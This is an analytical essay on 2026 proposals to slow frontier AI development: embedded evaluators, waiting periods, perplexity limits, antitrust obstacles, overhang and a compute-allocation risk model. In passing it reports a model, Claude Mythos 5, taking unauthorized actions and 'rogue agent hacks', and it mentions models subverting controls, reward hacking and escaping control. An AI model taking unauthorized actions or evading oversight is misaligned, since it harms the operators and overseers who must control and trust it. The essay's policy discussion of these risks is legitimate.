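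A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It gave the six-person METR team company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

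On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about a race, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

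In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Still, outsiders learned something from the first report. It prompted concern about how close companies were to recursive self-improvement, and some people called for new regulation.

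OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

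The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its six-week project as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to give them access beyond the original agreement. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. In return, Transluce kept some independence. It takes no payment and will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

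Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

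The timing suggests that OpenAI copied Anthropic, at least in making the promise. Altman answered within a day with nearly the same commitment, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But the Hugging Face attack had also given both companies a reason to act. It had embarrassed OpenAI, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. OpenAI had also let METR in to investigate the attack before either man made his pledge.

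Government pressure is another possible cause. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic cited both the accord and its own earlier pledge when it announced METR's access. OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that it was retreating to the weaker commitment. Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to make a quick promise, but it did not make OpenAI keep all of it.

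### Is the standard high enough?

Mowshowitz would not be satisfied even if rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices perfectly, because he considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate". He agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he objects that Anthropic pushes rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he doesn't think the better practices justify that push if they are still too weak. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can get others to improve, so the theory does not require Anthropic to lead.

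Amodei replies that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. He also cites Anthropic's record, saying it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though Mowshowitz finds that record mixed.

Amodei has come to agree in part with critics who call the standard low, and he has asked governments to raise it for everyone. When he called for pacing in September, he conceded that investing in safety was no longer enough. In November he asked for legislation on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development, with any federal law serving as a minimum that states could exceed. His concession implies that Anthropic's earlier practices would not have been enough for 2026, even if every rival had matched them.

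The value of pursuing safety through a commercial company depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic considered three possibilities in its 2023 essay. If alignment is easy, safety failures are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's actions matter less. If it is hard but solvable, good methods that spread through the industry could prevent a disaster, and Anthropic expected to do the most good in this case. If it is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world so that development could stop.

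The worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic admitted this, and said it should always act as though it might be in the worst case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the worst case, an industry that followed Anthropic's example might be more dangerous than it looked, because visible safety work would reassure people without solving the underlying problem.

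### LawZero and research without a commercial company

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says it aims for AI that is safe by design, meaning the AI will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany jointly gave LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), AFP reported.

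The grant shows that safety researchers can raise large sums without selling anything. It is about three times what METR raised in six months. But Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more, which suggests he doesn't expect US$216 million to be enough. Public money also depends on governments staying interested, while a company with customers can plan on next year's sales if it stays competitive.

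Political influence does not require a frontier company. Bengio, who does not sell a model, briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents in the autumn of 2026, and recalls that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Few nonprofits could get the same hearing, though, since Bengio shared computing's highest prize for work that modern AI is based on.

LawZero has a weaker answer on access. Bengio concedes that people inside frontier companies have vastly more information and resources for making change. He asks them to leave anyway, because he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. If many left, LawZero would gain the people it lacks. But Amodei's hiring mechanism needs safety-minded researchers who are willing to work for at least one frontier company. The more of them take Bengio's advice,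 the less pressure the remaining candidates can put on that company's rivals.

Even if LawZero's research succeeded, a safe design would protect people only if the builders of the most powerful systems adopted it, or if LawZero could build something good enough to replace those systems. Replacing them would take money on the scale of a frontier company. Persuading the builders would depend on their willingness to copy, which Anthropic also counts on, but LawZero could not take their customers as Anthropic can. Governments could instead order companies to adopt the design, but Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time.

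## Staying at the frontier while asking for a common speed limit

Bengio asks safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies, but Amodei wants them to stay and wants governments to limit how fast every company may go, including his own. The Hugging Face attack and the pace of AI progress changed his mind about speed. Amodei believes that progress became drastically faster around the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next ones. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in November, though neither company offered to stop competing.

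### Amodei's three steps

Embedded evaluators are the first step in Amodei's September plan. They matter to pacing because a promise to go slowly is worth little if rivals cannot check whether the company is keeping it.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. By November Amodei was describing this last step as coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls. By then the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

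The steps can come in any order, but the first is the only one Anthropic could take alone. Rivals were friendly about the plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which collected these replies, observes that each company can slow only itself, and that outside evaluators can look, warn and publish but cannot stop anything. The first step would therefore make a speed limit easier to check, but it would not create one.

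### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. Government could also block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

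The remaining two principles deal with speed. One would set a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement or understanding. The other, pacing, would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough. It makes companies pay for some of the damage they would otherwise leave to others, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe large enough to destroy society, including the courts.

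### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. A company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on March 1. Without the rule, it could use thousands of copies that day to write code and run experiments for the next model. Under a 60-day rule, it would have to use its older models for that work until April 30. Staff and outside evaluators could spend those weeks looking for bad behavior in the new model. As Amodei words the rule, the company could also use the new model for safety research, though some of that research might make later models more capable too.

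The wait would usually delay the next model by less than 60 days, because work would continue with the older model. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days, assuming that model takes more than *W* days to build. A 60-day wait would delay the next model by 30 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and by 10 days if it sped research up by a fifth. The rule would restrain companies most when each model helped greatly in building the next, which is when recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous.

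The phrase "significantly greater" leaves a loophole, because a company could improve a model in many small steps and argue that none was significant. Somebody would have to decide how to add the steps together. An evaluator would also have to see how the company was using its models internally, since no customer or regulator could tell from outside. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project like the idea but would make the wait longer. Their forecast of how much time the rule would gain "generously" assumes that it covers every incremental improvement.

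### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause differ in how much they rule out. His worry that authoritarian states would build AI first is an argument against a unilateral pause. It has little force against a pause that China joins and both sides can verify, so he can say he would support one. But Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, so the conditions for his support may never be met.

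The benefits of AI are a reason to keep any delay short, but not proof that there should be none, and Amodei accepts that some delay is worthwhile. His main difference from advocates of a halt is his remaining reason, the belief that people can build AI safely. If careful companies can keep the risk very small while they continue to advance, a pause sacrifices benefits for little gain. Otherwise, slowing the race mainly postpones the disaster. Amodei does not say what evidence would convince Anthropic that safe AI was impossible and that the company should stop.

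He also does not object to every interruption. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and set security criteria that each team had to meet before its members could return to their old jobs. He rejects an industry-wide stop with no assurance that rivals abroad will stop too.

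### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30 Amodei announced further steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in capabilities research. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

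| | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Gave embedded evaluators employee-like access | The same access, plus testing by agencies or licensed testers |
| New models in capabilities research | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Training | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Government power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk |
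| Release | Paused general release of new frontier models | Government power to block a release |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial sacrifice, but the safety gain is much smaller because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. They think the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, and that it is useful practice for a longer one.

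Anthropic can also end all of these steps at any time. That is understandable in an experiment, since committing to 90 days would put the company at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same. But the most demanding measures, including a wait several times as long and an outsider with authority to say no, all depend on action by Congress. Terry, who writes for the conservative magazine National Review, reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges how slowly legislators move, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

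### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's intelligence in November. These limits need a common measure, and Pachocki (2026) had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Developers can test it on text it wasn't trained on. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which falls as *p* rises. The model's loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

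OpenAI has tracked this loss score since at least 2019 and now measures it on its own private code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go below a first agreed score until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a specific milestone.

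Perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Publishing its scores also had a downside for OpenAI, because they show competitors how far it has got.

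Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI does not mean the same thing at Anthropic. An independent body could probably fix this by writing a common test and keeping it secret, though it would also have to keep similar material out of every company's training data.

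Kaplan's more serious objection is that the measure doesn't capture training done after pretraining. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The difference came from later training, especially the trial-and-error stage called reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects companies to do more of this if a limit covers only pretraining, and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path". Reward hacking, which arises in this kind of training, is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

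Pachocki argues that such methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. He may be right, but a limit has to restrain what a model can do, and o1 suggests that harnessing can add a great deal. A limit based only on perplexity would probably shift the race from one stage of training to another, though perplexity could still be useful as an early warning alongside tests of finished models.

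The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, while Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators. Without a verifier, each company would measure itself on private code against a limit it had helped set.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law forbids companies from agreeing to do many things that each could decide to do alone. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less, or to hold back better products, deprive customers of the benefits of competition. An agreement among AI companies to delay their next models closely fits that description.

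A good motive may not protect an agreement among AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would want to make much the same argument. They could argue that their case is different, for example because AI could harm people who are not customers, but executives may not want to test that theory in court.

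Before Amodei's plan, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and want to structure safety talks differently.

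Existing legal routes may be enough for joint safety work. The antitrust lawyer Miller finds several in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Unfortunately, pacing requires companies to agree on things like when to train the next model, which is much more likely to look like a cartel than sharing a method for detecting deception or news of an incident.

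Governments could deal with this by passing a narrow exemption that lets companies agree on safety limits, but not on prices or customers, if an agency approves each agreement. A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would be weaker, because states and private customers can also bring antitrust cases. Or the law could set the speed limit itself. Companies that obey the same statute have not conspired, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for a statute together. The main practical advantage of Amodei's November proposal over his second step in September is that a waiting period written into law needs no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

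### The White House accord

The main federal response so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not address the speed of development. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. Mascellino describes four layers: companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. They also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and best practices.

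None of those four layers limits how fast a company can train its next model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

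The regular meetings could help companies agree on how to test models. But the accord is not an act of Congress and cannot exempt the companies from antitrust law, so agreeing at a meeting to slow down would raise the same antitrust problem as agreeing anywhere else.

### Those who say it is too little

Lifland and his colleagues support much of Amodei's outline, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. But they object to using safety tests as the main way to set the pace, which would let a company advance once it or its regulator judged its safeguards good enough. They think such judgments will inevitably be contested because the science of risk assessment is in a poor state.

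The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. It defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives in a country or worldwide. That definition is stricter than Amodei's, which depends on whether companies are taking adequate time over safety. Under the project's definition, a company that passes every test and then races ahead is not pacing.

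A cap is practical to enforce because inspectors can count chips and check what they are running, whereas a safety test depends on whether the testers thought of the right question and whether the model behaved honestly. Unlike a limit on single training runs, a cap also restricts the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But it treats careful and careless companies alike, and regulators would have to keep lowering it if more capable models get more out of every experiment. Inspectors would also have to tell research apart from serving customers, since both run on the same kinds of chips, and decide whether alignment experiments count toward the cap. Counting them would slow some of the alignment work the cap is meant to make time for.

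Caps on computing look better as the main way to slow AI development for the next year or two, because people can already measure computing but cannot yet measure alignment well. Safety tests would still be necessary to determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Those who suspect a business plan

Other critics think the companies are asking for a slowdown because they would profit from it. The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If people accept that AI is too dangerous for most to build, they may conclude that only a few large companies should be allowed to build it. Others suspect marketing, since warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful enough to do a company's office work. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion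 potential market.

Scott Alexander considers all the conspiracy stories "clearly false" (Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Some people have also given up a great deal to sound the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, risking $2 million in shares.

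Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was worrying about an arms race and hoping that AI organizations would cooperate. Alexander adds that if these were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb".

This is convincing evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude, but it is less helpful to OpenAI. Alexander retells an account by Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avert an arms race and recalled that Brockman kept asking how to raise more money and how to win. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's proposal for common limits. He may have changed his mind in nine years, but his past views are little evidence that he is sincere now.

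Sincerity also doesn't settle the charge of regulatory capture, because a person can honestly fear AI and still favor rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. A better test is who would gain from each rule. Several of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. It would remain liable even after complying with the law, and states could pass stricter rules. A waiting period would most burden whichever company had the best model to use in its research. Lawfare notes that he has also repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for smaller developers away from the frontier, which a company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to do.

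Other parts of the plan would also suit the leading companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which mainly benefits companies that already have one. A new company trying to reach the frontier would also have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had much revenue. The broad antitrust exemption is the most suspicious request, because it would let a few competitors decide among themselves how fast the market moves. A public agency could impose the same delay on everyone without giving a few competitors that power, and its rules could leave room for new companies to catch up.

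## How much time a slowdown buys and what it is worth

An agency that imposed Amodei's waiting period on every frontier company would probably delay the most dangerous capabilities by a few months. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the proposal into their forecasting model. In their median forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that can do all AI research by roughly 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks if developers kept it up throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gains only 2 to 3 days.

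The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is more than Amodei asked for. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

### Why the gains are small

Each wait delays the next model by less than the wait's full length, because research continues with the previous model in the meantime, but the delays add up across models. If every new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, a 60-day wait delays each model by 20 days. Häggström supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 60-day waits would add up to 120 days of delay, and 14-day waits to 28.

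These round numbers are only an illustration, but they are close to the modeled results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both groups used the same model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

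Delaying a training run gains even less. While Anthropic delays its next pretraining run from November to January, its staff can still test better algorithms, prepare data and improve existing models. The January run will use everything they learn, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The company mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

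Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, the move could easily matter more than the late start.

For similar reasons, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the use of new models but not their training. A developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. If the rule also stopped training, developers would accumulate better methods for the next run and have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints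 for testing.

Amodei hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. The value of four extra months depends on how much time is left. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. On that forecast, four months would add nearly a third to the remaining time, which is worth having but far less than Amodei wants.

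The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The rule would matter most if AI were dramatically speeding up its own development, so someone who doubts this will happen should expect to give up little progress under it. The group thinks an American slowdown could gain at most about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

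### Hardware overhang

One objection to longer slowdowns is that computing power will accumulate in the meantime. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so when it ends companies can suddenly train much larger models. People who worry about this hardware overhang would rather see AI improve in small steps, so that everyone has a chance to notice problems and respond.

Suppose that the world's computing power doubles every nine months, that the largest training run uses a fixed share of it, and that governments forbid any run larger than today's largest for 18 months. When the pause ends, companies have enough chips for a run four times as large, and they jump straight to it. Without the pause, they would have trained a model with twice today's computing power after nine months and one with three times as much after about fourteen months, and people would have learned something from each.

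The pause prevents any model larger than today's for 18 months, but it barely delays the 4-unit model, because the chips for it arrive in month 18 either way.

| Length of pause | Largest possible run afterwards, if computing power keeps doubling every 9 months | If the pause halves its growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 units | 1.3 units |
| 9 months | 2 units | 1.4 units |
| 18 months | 4 units | 2 units |
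| 36 months | 16 units | 4 units |

Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a pause. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year through the 18-month pause, as Scher and colleagues estimate they do now, the first training run afterwards would be worth about 21 of today's units.

One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips during a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors wait to see what returns a new product brings before they pay for the next expansion. If no better product can appear, they have less reason to expand. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts that a pause would probably end the investment boom, leaving only the slow long-run improvement of chips, and opposes a pause for this reason. The objection that a pause would bring on a long AI winter is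 therefore in tension with the objection that it would lead to a sudden jump, because each outcome makes the other less likely.

This reply is weaker if companies do well financially during the pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Selling existing models would keep revenue coming in, which companies could spend on more chips. So measures that reduce what a slowdown costs companies may also increase the overhang.

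A limit can cover experiments as well as large training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. This result depends on ruling out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If that is possible, restricting chips will restrain progress much less.

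Governments could also avoid the jump in the example by raising the limit gradually, as long as the agreement held. The AI Futures Project is more worried that an international agreement would collapse, because years of unused computing power would then be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff. For this reason, its Plan A lets each side destroy the other's new chips. It considers such measures less important for a short slowdown within one country.

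Overhang is a good reason not to pause only the largest training runs until a fixed date, but it is a much weaker objection to a limit that also covers experiments and rises slowly. Even in the worst version of the example, the 4-unit model arrives no earlier than it would have without a pause.

### What the time could be worth: Gan's model

A slowdown frees computing power as well as time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan models a regulator who divides one company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

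The model covers the period from the point at which AI fully automates coding to the point at which it beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so halving that share slows research by about 29% at first. The company's total computing power doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power. If the company gives a constant share *x* to capability research, it finishes after

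*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)) months.

Reducing *x* from 0.5 to 0.25, which halves capability research for the whole period, raises the result from 18 months to 22.1, a gain of only about four months. The gain would be 7.5 months if computing power did not grow. It is smaller with growth because the slower company reaches each stage later, when it has more chips.

Danger comes from two sources. State risk builds up each month that a dangerous model exists, because the model keeps getting opportunities to escape control or cause harm. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. Gan writes the chance of catastrophe per month as

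(*h* + *k* × pace of capability) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is state risk, *k* is step risk and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* change with capability. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger, so knowledge gained early is worth more than the same knowledge gained late.

In this model, slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing AI systems. If researchers learned nothing, moving computing power from capability research to safety would increase the danger.

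Gan then lets the regulator deprive customers of services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant larger share for safety | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Most of the safety work early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through the rise in capability | The remainder | 51% |

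If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the best of these policies reduces it to 14%. Customers give up the least when the company does safety work early, while it has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. Early safety work also protects against most of the danger still to come.

None of these policies slows capability research. At this level of sacrifice, letting the regulator slow it as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point in the best policies Gan tested. This seems to count against the view that safety researchers mainly lack time. But slowing becomes more useful when society is willing to give up more. If society accepts customers losing 69% of their services over the period, taking computing power only from them lowers the risk to 30%. Cutting capability research as well lowers it to between 15% and 21%, with delays of about three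 to five months.

### Should customers or capability research give up the computing power?

Moving a percentage point from capability research to safety lowers danger 25% more than moving the same point from customers, because it also gains time. But customers then wait longer for better models, and possibly for more computing power.

When the period ends, the company no longer needs chips for capability research. If it can immediately use them to serve customers, finishing early is very valuable to customers, so it is better for them to give up some services now. If it can't, perhaps because it built the chips into systems suited to training, a delay harms customers little, and capability research should contribute computing power too. In Gan's main calculation, customers are the better source if they can receive more than 63.5% of the computing power when the period ends.

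The answer also depends on how the company already divides its computing power. Once capability research takes more than about 64%, the company loses less by cutting it, whatever happens at the end. Gan cites Anthropic's financial statements, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. By that figure, the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, but the figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share may be below 64%.

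Gan's way of valuing services matters even more. He assumes each additional unit of service is worth less than the one before. If the value falls faster than he assumes, capability research should give up some of its share in every case, but if it falls more slowly, customers should provide all the extra computing power.

### The inputs are judgments

Gan took his most important numbers from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" while stressing its uncertainty. These include the 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the reduction to 40% with good regulation. Gan warns that his results are not estimates of the real probability.

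The 40% figure is especially questionable. The AI Futures Project meant it as the risk under a system in which outside assessors limit how much danger a company may create each month. Gan treats it as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start, and infers from it that ordinary safety work, with 5% of computing power, halves all later danger about every eight months. Since the model assumes safety research is that productive, it is not surprising that giving researchers more computing power helps a lot.

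If researchers are much less productive, the case for slowing weakens. Below about 16% of that productivity, taking computing power from capability research reduces danger less than taking it from customers does, because the time gained no longer makes up for the extra months spent living with dangerous models.

Gan also assumes in his main case that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, because a system still under control by then could help align its successors. In one test without this assumption, a policy with the same cost to customers leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. A reader who expects superintelligence to be the hardest system to control, as MIRI does, has much less reason to be reassured by the fall from 75% to 51%.

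Gan's model also assumes that a gain in capability carries the same step risk whether it takes a month or a year. He notes that a pause followed by a faster catch-up could therefore lower the danger even if nobody learned anything, because the world would spend less time at each dangerous level. People who worry about overhang believe that the speed of a sudden jump is itself dangerous, which the model cannot represent.

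### Does safety research need frontier models?

Researchers might need a frontier model either to study it or to have it do the research. A slowdown affects these two uses differently.

Researchers can already study plenty of misbehavior in today's models, and they would still have those models during a slowdown. Some problems, however, may appear only in models that nobody has built yet. Researchers cannot study those problems during a halt, but they could during a waiting period after each new model. This favors frequent shorter delays over one long stop, unless the next model is already too dangerous to build.

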